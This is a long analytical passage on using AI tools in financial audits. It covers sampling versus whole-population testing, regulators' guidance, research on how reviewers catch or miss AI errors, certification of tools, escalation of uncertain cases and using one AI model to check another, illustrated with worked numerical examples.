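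With time for 360 sheets, a sensible plan would combine these methods. The team could read the sheets for the 36 largest contracts, then one for each of the 25 templates, then 299 at random from the rest. AS 2315 supports starting with the largest contracts, because auditors should individually examine items that could by themselves exceed the tolerable misstatement. The random 299 offer some protection against faults that nobody thought of. This plan would use all 60 hours, leaving no time to follow up any errors.

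### Two million entries and 10,189 flags

Software has a clear advantage over sampling when errors are rare and the data is easy to compare. If a company has 2 million journal entries and 200 of them are wrong, a random sample of 360 entries has only about a 3.5% chance of including any of the wrong ones.

Suppose a tool screens all 2 million entries. It flags 95% of the wrong ones, or 190, and only 0.5% of the correct ones. But there are 1,999,800 correct entries, so that 0.5% adds 9,999 false flags. The team receives 10,189 flags, and fewer than 2% of them are real errors. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, slightly longer than reading all of the machine company's test sheets.

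The tool still helps a great deal. A flagged entry is about 186 times as likely to be wrong as a random one, and a team that checks 360 randomly chosen flags should find six or seven real errors. Among the nearly 2 million entries without a flag, only ten are wrong.

The team could also make the tool less sensitive. If it then flagged 80% of the wrong entries and 0.05% of the correct ones, it would raise about 1,160 flags, 160 of them real errors. Checking them would take about 193 hours, but the tool would miss 40 errors instead of ten. That might be acceptable if the missed entries are small, but very damaging if someone has hidden a fraud in them.

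The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) discusses when such adjustments are acceptable. Auditors may refine a tool if they misunderstood the business or set their expectations badly. For example, a tool that flags every Sunday entry isn't useful at a shop that opens on Sundays. They shouldn't adjust a tool just to reduce the work, to get the same number of flags as last year, or to hide the effects of bad data. If they don't have time to investigate the flags, they should change the audit plan.

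### Can auditors ignore a flag?

The IAASB's guidance allows auditors to test a representative sample of the flags that suggest a misstatement, rather than every flag, if the sample gives them a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them. They may first group the flags by amount, date or another shared feature. More controversially, in some cases they may instead run other tests on the original population.

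Some audit regulators objected that a team could use this to escape a long list of flags and go back to ordinary sampling. They argued that auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen, according to the IAASB's catalogue of technology issues. This example supports their objection. A team that set aside the 10,189 flags and tested 60 random entries would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any error, so it would probably get a clean result while holding a list that contains 190 errors. Setting the flags aside would be more defensible if the team used a large value-weighted sample to show that the total error was small. The IAASB gave the issue high priority and included it in the project that led to the August 2026 drafts.

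The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) revised two US standards, AS 1105 on evidence and AS 2301 on responding to risks. The amendments deal with technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse information in electronic form. According to the PCAOB, they apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for calendar-year companies they first affect audits of the 2026 accounts.

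Under the revised AS 2301, auditors who identify items for further investigation in a test of details should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. A test of details examines individual items in an account, for example by checking the date, amount or terms of a sale. The PCAOB deliberately didn't specify how many flagged items auditors have to investigate, or how. It suggests that they may be able to treat items flagged for the same reason as a group. If hundreds of payments differ from their invoices only because of exchange rates, auditors don't need to investigate each one from scratch. Unrelated items may need individual attention.

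The amendments also cover items that auditors didn't select. If a team picks specific items to test, it should consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest, and if so, test those too. This matters for tools like the risk-scoring one in the FRC's contract example. One danger of that design, according to the FRC, is that auditors may believe they have no responsibilities for the contracts below the threshold.

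Another change, in the revised AS 1105, is that an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each objective. For example, a team might run the contract reader both to find risky types of contract and to test whether the recorded revenue is right. A run that is good enough to find the risky types may not be good enough to test the revenue.

The PCAOB limited the project to certain aspects of technology-assisted analysis and left out matters specific to AI, but the new rules on tests of details apply whichever tool a team uses. Revenue at the machine company would need such tests because US standards require them for significant risks, and comparing totals with expectations isn't enough. The contract reader seems to perform a test of details, since it examines the terms of each contract. But the auditor should apply suitable procedures to every item selected for testing,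 and the contract reader hasn't done that for a contract whose delivery note it never opened.

### If the tool flags nothing

Several commenters on the US proposal asked whether a whole-population test that finds no discrepancies is sufficient evidence. Their example was a tool that matches every quantity invoiced to the quantity shipped. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. It noted that auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts.

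A PCAOB board member warned an advisory group in 2025 that unclear standards could push firms back to less effective manual methods. The PCAOB's own research gives this concern some support, as it found that some auditors were reluctant to use technology-assisted analysis when they were unsure how the regulator would see it. But inspectors have also found teams that used such analysis without properly evaluating the flagged items or the reliability of the company's data.

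The PCAOB was right not to promise that a clean result would be enough. A tool that compares a company's invoices with its shipping records will flag nothing if someone has forged both. Clearer examples would help firms, but firms would still need to know what a particular test can detect.

A test of every item is also limited to what the company has provided. For reasons like this, the IAASB advises auditors to keep using performance materiality even when a tool tests an entire population. A tool may also check for only some of the ways an account can be wrong. For example, the contract reader may calculate the right revenue from a signed contract without confirming that the customer exists.

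### More contracts, weaker tests

A numerical example helps in weighing the FRC's warning that a whole-population test may be less conclusive about each item than traditional work. Suppose the contract reader has a 20% chance of misreading a certain clause, and that if it does, it misreads the clause in every contract. The comparison is with a person who tests 50 randomly chosen contracts and recognises the error whenever they see it.

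| Error in the company's revenue | Chance that the person misses it | Chance that the tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 contracts, each wrong by £6,000 | About 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Ten contracts, each wrong by £200,000 | 95% | 1 in 5 |

The tool is far better than a person checking a sample at finding the error that appears in ten contracts, but far worse at finding the one that appears in 2,000. Reading more contracts doesn't improve its chances, because it makes the same mistake each time. If its mistakes were independent, a tool with a 20% chance of missing the error in each of the ten contracts would almost never miss all ten. A person who noticed only 60% of the errors they saw would still miss the widespread one in only about one audit in 600.

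The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more deficient outputs from an AI tool if the tool still reduces audit risk more than the alternatives would. On these figures, that supports using the contract reader to look for rare errors while still testing 50 contracts by hand. If the team dropped the hand testing, it would have a 1-in-5 chance of missing the £12 million error that the hand-tested sample was almost certain to find.

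## How well do people catch errors in AI work?

A manager who notices only 60% of the errors in the test sheets has to read many more sheets to reach the same conclusion. Experiments on auditors suggest that the real rate may be lower.

Researchers usually measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting errors in work papers and asking auditors to review them. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises earlier experiments, in which reviewers rarely found more than half of the errors, even in very simplified cases. In a more realistic experiment by Owhoso and colleagues, reviewers found fewer than half, although specialists in the client's industry found 75% of the errors common in that industry.

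All of this research predates generative AI. Checking one contract is also simpler than reviewing a whole file, so a careful manager might do better on the AI-drafted sheets. But the research shows that reviewers missed many errors long before AI tools wrote work papers.

### Which reviewer finds which error

Auditing researchers distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied price, from conceptual ones, such as misreading what a test result means. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that senior auditors were more accurate on conceptual errors and staff auditors on mechanical ones. Gold and colleagues report the same pattern at the next level, with managers better on conceptual errors and seniors on mechanical ones. The machine company's audit manager is therefore well placed to notice that the contract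 reader has confused a warranty with a service agreement, but perhaps not that it has misread a 3 as an 8.

Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that reviewers were also overconfident in their judgements about errors in work papers, with no difference between staff and seniors. A manager's confidence that work papers are free of errors is therefore weak evidence that they are.

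A firm might split the review so that juniors check the numbers and managers check the reasoning. In the Journal of Accountancy, Bamber and Ramsay advised caution about this kind of specialisation because it didn't make review more efficient when they tested it. They recommended that juniors and managers both check the numbers and the reasoning.

Two full readings take twice as long, though. In 60 hours, the team could have two people each read the same 180 sheets, instead of one person reading 360. If each reader independently notices 60% of errors, the pair will notice 84% of the errors in the sheets they read. If 1% of sheets are wrong, the pair would find about 1.5 errors on average, and the single reader about 2.2. Second readings make most sense for the largest contracts, where one missed error could be expensive.

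### When auditors trust AI too little

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than identical advice from a person. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found it among auditors judging a bank's allowance for loan losses. Every auditor saw the same evidence from their own firm that the allowance was too low, but some were told it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

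The working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports results for 170 audit seniors. When the bank had updated its collateral values uniformly from market data, the seniors proposed adjustments that were 43% smaller on average if the evidence came from the AI system. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. The auditors seem to have doubted the AI mainly when the client's own figures looked reliable.

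This result depends somewhat on leaving out 29 people who answered questions about the case wrongly. With all 199 people included, the interaction between the source of the evidence and the bank's method was no longer statistically significant.

Mark Peecher and colleagues examined one possible cause of algorithm aversion in two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). They then judged an aggressive discount rate set by the client's management, which is the rate used to convert future cash into today's value. A specialist told every auditor that the rate was aggressive, and the advice differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026).

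Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which often included data analytics and IT, were more likely to severely discount the AI-supported advice. Moone calls the effect strong but does not report its size.

*Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* reports an experiment in which auditors were more willing to rely on advice from algorithms that learn than on advice from a static algorithm (Gies Business, 2025). Firms that freeze a model's version to keep it testable may therefore give up a quality that makes auditors trust it.

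Aversion to AI may fade as its use becomes normal in finance. In a study described by the Wisconsin School of Business, Cassandra Estep and her colleagues gave 115 financial executives an auditor's estimate of a patent's value. Emory Business' *The use of AI in financial reporting* reports that the executives accepted a larger cut in the patent's value when both the auditor and their own company had used AI, because they saw the auditor's figure as more accurate.

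### When reviewers trust AI too much

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, such as £25,500 of revenue on the £30,000 contract, or to miss a problem the tool didn't raise, such as a return clause.

There is less direct evidence about auditors. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's *AI Use in Auditing* cites a 2011 study by Seow in which novices who had to explore on their own found more control weaknesses than those who relied on a system. That system was much simpler than today's AI tools, so the most relevant recent experiments come from other professions.

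Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was deliberately wrong and was labelled as either a colleague's or an AI system's. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right mark.

Teachers gave their own marks after seeing a mark of 5 attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When the student deserved an 8, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 were off by about 1.4 points on average. The AI label increased this error by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%. When the student deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague.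 They still deferred to it more than to a colleague when its mark was too harsh. Auditors who say they distrust an AI tool may likewise not check its work more carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

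| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a bad suggestion.

A smaller study used a task closer to auditing. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals an AI model's analyses of sales data, described in plain language. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered bonuses to those who found the most. The participants still often missed flaws serious enough to cause a bad decision, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. They were better at spotting wrong logic than at noticing what was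 missing. Most didn't object, for example, when an explanation of sales peaks ignored holidays.

### Why the same person can do both

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments on aversion gave people sound advice and those on automation bias gave them wrong advice. Suppose a reviewer can't tell good test sheets from bad ones and accepts 70% of each. An experimenter who used only good sheets would conclude that the reviewer trusts AI too little, while one who used only bad sheets would conclude that the reviewer trusts it far too much. Whether auditors trust a tool in the right cases should therefore matter more to a firm than how much they trust it overall.

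Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's view and their own as independent, a mistake auditors could easily make too. If the staff auditor and the contract reader both rely on an incorrect delivery note, their agreement doesn't make the date any more likely to be right.

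People seem to accept an AI tool's answer too readily when they see it first, have little experience, find it hard to check, or have seen the tool get many answers right. They seem to discount sound AI advice when it contradicts another figure that looks well supported, or when AI makes them feel less competent.

In an audit, automation bias and algorithm aversion can both favour the client. If a sheet wrongly shows the company's revenue as correct, automation bias leaves the error in the accounts. Algorithm aversion may also leave an error there if a sheet correctly shows that revenue is £6,000 too high but the finance director has a neat spreadsheet showing otherwise. It is somewhat encouraging that the teachers took the AI more seriously when it was strict, but they had no students arguing for a higher mark.

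### Volume, deadlines and polished writing

Reviewing test sheets for 60 hours differs greatly from rating 50 mammograms or marking one exercise. Errors may also be much rarer in the test sheets. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, but if 0.4% of the contract reader's sheets are wrong, a manager will read 250 on average to reach the first bad one. If ten correct suggestions were enough to build trust among radiologists, 249 correct sheets could well build more.

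Review time is also easy to cut. *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, a study of public sector auditors, found that review hours varied with time pressure, the size of the audited organisation and the reviewer's style. Suppose a deadline leaves the machine company's manager with 30 hours. They could read 180 sheets at ten minutes each or all 360 at five. If they notice 60% of errors at the slower pace, reading all the sheets finds more errors only if they still notice more than 30% of them. That seems doubtful, because in five minutes they might not open the contract.

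Many people worry that fluent writing makes AI errors harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) describe an experiment that would test it by varying how polished the text is while keeping the content and a planted logical error the same, but they haven't reported results. For now, fluency is a reason for caution, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of its effect.

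How well reviewers detect errors also depends partly on how familiar they are with the preparer and on whether the preparer has tailored the workpaper to their tastes, according to Gold and colleagues. Compliance Week reports an experiment by Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman, who asked nearly 120 Big Four managers whether they agreed with an audit team about a $1.2 million inventory write-down. Frank and Hoffman concluded that reviewers sometimes give a team the benefit of the doubt even when they try not to.

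The manager could give the contract reader a similar benefit of the doubt because the firm approved it. They also can't tell from its sheets which contracts were difficult for it to handle, whereas a human junior might have mentioned this.

### What helps reviewers

One promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that look for security flaws in software, cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. The staff auditor could read the £30,000 contract and work out the £24,000 before opening the AI's sheet. This takes longer than checking the sheet, and it only helps with contracts that a person reads. But a team that still tests 50 contracts by hand can get the benefit without extra work if the testers don't look at the tool's answers first.

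Links to sources should also help, because they make an output easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. A link from "three years of servicing" to clause 7 makes that claim quick to check, but it can't reveal a clause that the sheet leaves out.

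A clear layout may help people catch obvious errors. In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the AI's explanations into separate steps. One task was to find the best price in a range, but the AI had tested only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this with the new layout, compared with five of ten with the original one. When the researchers also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. These groups are tiny, but the last result is a reason to be wary of giving reviewers more text to read.

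Making reviewers explain the work themselves doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. Participants in Virk and Liu's study had to restate the AI's method in their own words and still missed critical flaws. The study had no comparison group without this step, so it may have helped a little. A better question for the test sheets would be one that a person can't answer without opening the contract, such as which clause sets the service period.

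Evidence that warnings help is mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with medical tasks and concluded that warnings reduce the influence of AI bias on people. Virk and Liu's participants saw a warning on every task and still missed many errors. A warning costs almost nothing, so firms might as well include one, but they shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

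None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers or limiting how much they read in a day. Rotation might help because a new reviewer hasn't just seen 249 correct sheets, but they would also know less about the company and the tool's usual mistakes. Daily limits seem sensible because attention fades, but to find the right limit, a firm would have to compare how many errors its own reviewers catch early and late in the day.

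Remedies for algorithm aversion might also make auditors accept more bad advice. In Peecher's experiments, auditors who wrote about their strengths discounted AI-supported advice less, but that advice was sound, so the experiments didn't test for this risk.

A reviewer who finds an error also has to report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found an error after the formal review had ended. Auditors were more willing to report it in an office that treated errors as something to learn from than in one that blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors. With an AI tool, one report can expose a fault in thousands of sheets, so a firm has a strong reason not to punish the person who accepted the first faulty sheet.

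### Will juniors still learn to review?

Today's managers learned to review work papers partly by preparing them. If AI tools prepare them instead, juniors may become reviewers without having done the work they review. Samiolo, Spence and Toh interviewed 44 auditors, regulators and AI software providers, and argue that seemingly simple audit tasks involve a good deal of judgement. Comparing a contract with a delivery note, for instance, teaches a junior what a suspicious delivery note looks like.

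A similar problem arose before generative AI, when firms began sending basic tasks to cheaper service centres. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, tested the consequences with accounting students. Students who prepared basic audit tests before reviewing work papers found more of the planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Students also reviewed better with a high-ranking auditor present, especially if they had prepared tests first.

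People can also lose skills they once had. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a study by Asatiani and colleagues in which people who had done a task through a system could no longer do it when the system was gone. They also cite Dowling and Leech, who found that novice auditors using a restrictive system felt they were better auditors because it made the work easy. Overconfident juniors would supervise an AI tool poorly.

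In a poll by Caseware, which sells audit software, 88% of auditors agreed at least to some degree that AI risks undermining professional judgement, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*.

Firms reply that they can train people instead. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly at audit firms, who described limiting AI tools to narrow tasks, keeping their use optional and giving early-career auditors extra training. But these are the firms' intentions, and the interviews didn't measure anyone's skill. They also predate the firms' latest agents. An agent that drafts every test sheet leaves a junior much less to do than an optional tool for one narrow task.

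AI may also make juniors more capable while they use it. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best, so expertise still helped. The comparison doesn't show whether the novices learned anything they could use later to catch the AI's mistakes.

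In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments that could help, but the paper reports no results. They expect auditors who hand a task to generative AI to be less motivated afterwards and to show worse judgement on the next task. If they are right, training in technical skills alone won't be enough. Neither side has long-term evidence about people who began their careers with these tools.

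The reply is still partly convincing, because Carrasco's students improved after preparing tests in an exercise, not after years on real audits. This suggests that practice matters more than whether the work is for a real client. Firms could have juniors prepare test sheets from old contracts and compare their answers with an expert's. Testing the 50 contracts by hand would also give juniors real practice, but at ten minutes each, that is only about eight hours for the whole team.

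## Can testing the tool replace reading its outputs?

A team with 60 hours can read only 360 of the machine company's 10,000 test sheets, and will probably miss many of the errors in those. The firm might do better to certify the contract reader, which means testing it thoroughly and approving it for a stated use before audit teams may rely on it. If the tool does well on contracts for which the firm already knows the right answers, perhaps people can leave most of its sheets unread.

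Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, addressed this question in its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it calls the first such guidance from any audit regulator. That claim is more accurate for agentic AI than for generative AI, because the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, had already covered generative tools in *12 building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025).

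The FRC says its guidance codifies good practice and was not a response to quality problems it had identified. The guidance is therefore more useful for understanding how certified tools should work than how well they have worked so far.

### Four sources of confidence

The FRC says a firm can gain confidence in a tool's outputs from the tool's design, from certification, from staff education and governance, and from human review.

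Good design prevents some errors. The firm can have the contract-reading tool extract terms in one step and interpret them in another, leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, and make the tool cite a clause for every term. It can also use fixed rules to reject outputs that lack a source or contain an implausible figure. Fixing more of the workflow in advance usually lowers the risk, but it also reduces the number of tasks the tool can handle.

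Certification covers what goes into the tool, how its parts fit together and what comes out. Firms rarely get to see a language model's training data or internal logic, so they must rely more on testing the outputs than they would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing typical cases, unusual ones and cases that target known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. It also suggests using a wide variety of cases, because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly.

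Staff education covers when to use the tool and how to review its work. Governance sets rules, such as which prompts auditors may use. Human review means checking the finished output and, with an agentic tool, some of the intermediate steps.

If a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm may need less review. Conversely, Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, said at a conference that a firm can probably tolerate more errors in testing if its teams will review the outputs very thoroughly, according to *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, a blog post by the audit software company DataSnipper.

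Suppose one contract reader gets 4% of sheets wrong, and people read every sheet and notice 60% of the errors. That leaves errors in 1.6% of the sheets. A better reader that gets 1.6% wrong leaves as many without any review, and saves the team about 1,670 hours. But without review, the firm depends entirely on its evidence that the error rate really is 1.6%.

The FRC doesn't say how low the rate should be. The right level depends on how auditors will use the output, and the FRC leaves it to the firm's professional judgement. It adds that some work of each kind may be appropriate for every tool, so it doesn't say that good test results could replace people altogether.

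### Board minutes and contracts

In the guidance's two worked examples, an imaginary firm makes very different choices about review. One example involves a tool that summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the other involves the tool that scores customer contracts by risk.

| Step | Board minutes | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the documents | Software divides the minutes into labelled passages that the model can cite | Software does the same with the contracts |
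| First task for the language model | Summarise each meeting | Extract terms that may signal risk, such as refunds |
| Second task | Look for themes across all the meetings | Evaluate terms that need interpretation, such as whether a machine and its servicing are separate promises |
| Result | One summary with references to the minutes | A risk score for each contract, which ordinary software calculates |
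| Check by a person | The auditor reads the minutes and corroborates the summary | The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know of the company |
| Use in the audit | Helps the auditor identify risks | Selects contracts for the auditor to test |

The imaginary firm relies mainly on human review for the minutes. It considered a more complex system that might have let auditors skip the originals, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. It also judged that having people read the minutes was the more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because people read them, the firm can accept more errors in certification than it otherwise would.

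The summary may save little time if the auditor reads everything anyway. It is mainly useful because it can flag what deserves a closer look, or a theme that someone reading one meeting at a time might miss. The firm also tells auditors not to treat it as a complete account of the company's year.

The contract example relies much more on certification. The firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, using contracts that vary in industry, vocabulary and number of risk signs. It also checks whether sensible combinations of risk signs produce sensible scores. Since nobody reviews the classifications one by one, the FRC calls the tool's test performance at extracting and evaluating terms "a good proxy" for its performance on real audits.

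The firm can then adjust the score above which a contract goes to an auditor. If the tool often missed refund clauses in testing, the firm could lower this threshold so that auditors test more contracts. The firm also considers how thoroughly auditors test the selected contracts and what other revenue work the team does.

This tool only selects contracts for people to test, whereas the machine company's contract reader also concludes whether the revenue is right, on 9,640 sheets that nobody opens. Neither example covers a tool whose unread conclusions serve as audit evidence, so a firm that uses the contract example to justify such a tool is going beyond the guidance.

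Even for selecting contracts, the example has a gap. The imaginary firm tells auditors who are testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the tool has ranked contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected. But if the tool overlooks refund clauses with unusual wording, the contracts containing them may all score too low for anyone to open them. A team could also read 59 contracts chosen at random from below the threshold, which would take roughly ten hours. If the tool had overlooked something in 5% of all the contracts below the threshold, a careful reader would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

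### One test for 500 audits

To certify with 95% confidence that the contract reader gets fewer than 0.1% of contracts wrong, someone has to check 2,995 sheets and find no errors. That takes 499 hours, far more than the machine company's audit team has. But if the firm uses the reader on 500 audits, a central team can do the checking once for all of them, which works out to about an hour per audit.

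The central team can also use better reviewers. It could have two experts work out the right answer for each test contract before they see the tool's answer. Few audit teams would have time for that in January, when the partner is waiting to sign.

However, certification measures how the tool performs on average, while an audit opinion is about one company. Suppose the reader produces 10,000 sheets on each of the firm's 500 audits, or 5 million in total. Its only errors are at the machine company, where it misreads an unusual contract template and passes all 2,000 wrongly recorded contracts as correct. Its overall error rate is 0.04%, within the 0.1% limit, but it has missed the whole £12 million misstatement.

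A small sample on each audit offers good protection against this kind of failure. If the machine company's team reads 59 random sheets and notices only 60% of the errors in them, it has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of finding none of the 2,000 errors. Certification is best for ruling out a low error rate across many audits, while the sample is best for finding out that the tool doesn't suit this company. A firm that has done both could reasonably let the team read far fewer than 360 sheets, although the team would still need other protection against rare but large errors.

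### When the test no longer applies

Test results are good evidence only of how the tool handles documents like those in the test. A firm might certify the contract reader on clean PDFs from large British companies, and a team might then use it on faded scans or contracts in Polish. The FRC's imaginary firm therefore lets a team use the tool only if the audited company, its revenue and its contracts meet set criteria.

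A test can also overstate a tool's accuracy if the developers have already seen the answers. Developers often use test results to improve prompts, and the FRC expects design and testing to inform each other. But if developers keep adjusting the contract reader until it handles the same 300 contracts, its score on those contracts will become a less reliable guide to how it handles new ones. The firm should hold back some contracts for the final test.

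Prompts are another weak point. If auditors write their own, the central team can't test them in advance, so the FRC says more extensive review may be appropriate. In both of its examples, auditors use prompts that specialists wrote and tested. This is less flexible, because an auditor who notices something odd about the machine company's warranties can't ask the tool about it without using an untested prompt. That seems acceptable for a tool that produces evidence, since the auditor can still investigate by hand.

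The model may also change. Firms can recertify a tool by putting it through the approval process again. The FRC lists several possible reasons to do so, including an update that materially changes performance, a materially different use, problems that staff have noticed and the passage of time. To find out whether an update matters, a firm could run the same set of contracts with known answers through the old and new versions. This could show that the new version corrects five errors but makes 12 new ones, which an unchanged average score on another test might hide.

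Monitoring how a tool performs after its release can reveal faults that are too rare for any one team to notice. Suppose a fault spoils one sheet in 1,000 on all 500 audits. A team that reads 59 sheets has less than a 6% chance of opening a spoiled one, and would probably treat it as a one-off. If all 500 teams report their findings to the central team, those findings will cover 29,500 sheets. About 30 of those sheets would contain the fault, and reviewers who notice 60% of errors would report about 18. If many of those reports involve the same template, the firm should be able to identify the cause.

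Firms can also release a tool to a few teams before they fully certify it. The FRC says these teams often carry out the usual procedures in full alongside the AI. This takes extra work, but it lets the firm compare the tool's answers with human work on real clients' documents, which no test set can fully reproduce.

### How the largest firms certify tools

In 2024 the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms how they approved software for audits. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) covers all automated tools used to assess risks or obtain evidence, most of which were conventional data analytics. All six firms had a certification process and tested whether tools worked as intended and gave reliable outputs. But some had no formal written policy for the process, and some had never formally certified certain older tools. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the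 certification form, while others told auditors about them in training and guidance.

The firms were weaker on what happened after approval. Most recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to recognize when a change required recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One recertified every tool at least every three years, which the FRC praised as a backstop. Three years is a sensible interval for a stable spreadsheet routine but a very long one for a language model from an outside vendor.

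None of the six firms had a formal way to measure how its tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. A firm with only that count could know that 500 teams had used its contract reader, but not whether the sheets were right.

The firms were also still planning the certification steps that AI needs, such as assessing the training data and recording the model's version. Some were already using machine learning tools in audits, and the FRC urged them to make these changes as soon as possible. The firms then used generative AI only for tools such as chatbots, not to obtain evidence.

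They may have improved since. In *Audit's not so secret agents*, Alkan reports that Paul Goodhew, who leads innovation in EY's global audit business, said the firm tests and certifies its AI capabilities before release and then monitors them. EY watches for "model drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. In Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*, an EY representative said that years of development, testing and feedback had helped the firm decide how much human review its agents need. This is the trade-off the FRC describes, but outsiders can't judge whether EY struck the right balance without knowing what it tested and how often the agents were wrong.

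The regulator has had little chance to check. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, but inspectors saw only limited use on the audits they examined. DataSnipper attributes this partly to a one-year lag between audits and inspections. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI on audits, and McConnon told the conference that the review would cover eight firms. The review would be most useful if it compared the tools' test results with the errors people later found on real audits.

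### Letting the tool ask for help

A firm can reduce its reliance on certification by having the tool refer difficult cases to a person, which the FRC calls escalation. In the contract example, the model is prompted to request human judgement if it is unsure whether to extract a passage or how to evaluate it. The firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts.

Escalation could make good use of an auditor's time. The machine company's team could read the 360 sheets that are hardest to get right instead of 360 random ones. But this works only if the sheets the model marks as uncertain are the ones it gets wrong.

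According to the FRC, some models are less prone than others to sounding confident when they are unsure. The guidance lists this separately from reasoning ability, so a firm can't assume the model that reasons best will also be best at escalating.

Suppose a firm compares two models for its contract reader, and each would get 100 of the 10,000 contracts wrong if it had to answer every time. When allowed to escalate, the first model escalates 90 of those 100 contracts and gives wrong answers for 10, while the second escalates 40 and gives wrong answers for 60. A test that required an answer for every contract would rate the two models as equally accurate, so the firm should also measure how often each one gives a wrong answer instead of escalating.

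A tool that escalates too many answers can overwhelm the team. If the contract reader escalates 5% of the machine company's contracts, people will have 500 to read, which takes about 83 hours. The firm therefore has to test how many correct answers the tool escalates as well as how many wrong ones it fails to escalate.

Some warning signs don't depend on the model reporting uncertainty. Software can escalate a contract if two runs give different answers, if the sheet cites no delivery note, or if the prices of the machine and the servicing don't add up to the total. These checks are easy to run and would catch some of the mistakes the model reports with confidence, but not all. If the model confuses the two-year warranty with the three-year service agreement on every run, it will report £25,500 of revenue each time, and its figures will still add up.

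### Using AI to check AI

If people can't read all 10,000 sheets, a second AI model can review the first one's work. The FRC suggests this as one way to design a tool, which can then improve the output, reject it or escalate it to a person. The FRC says that even the same model can provide a meaningful review if its instructions give it different priorities. Several models can also attempt the same task, and a person or another model can then choose the best answer or combine the answers.

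How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of the errors in the test sheets. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

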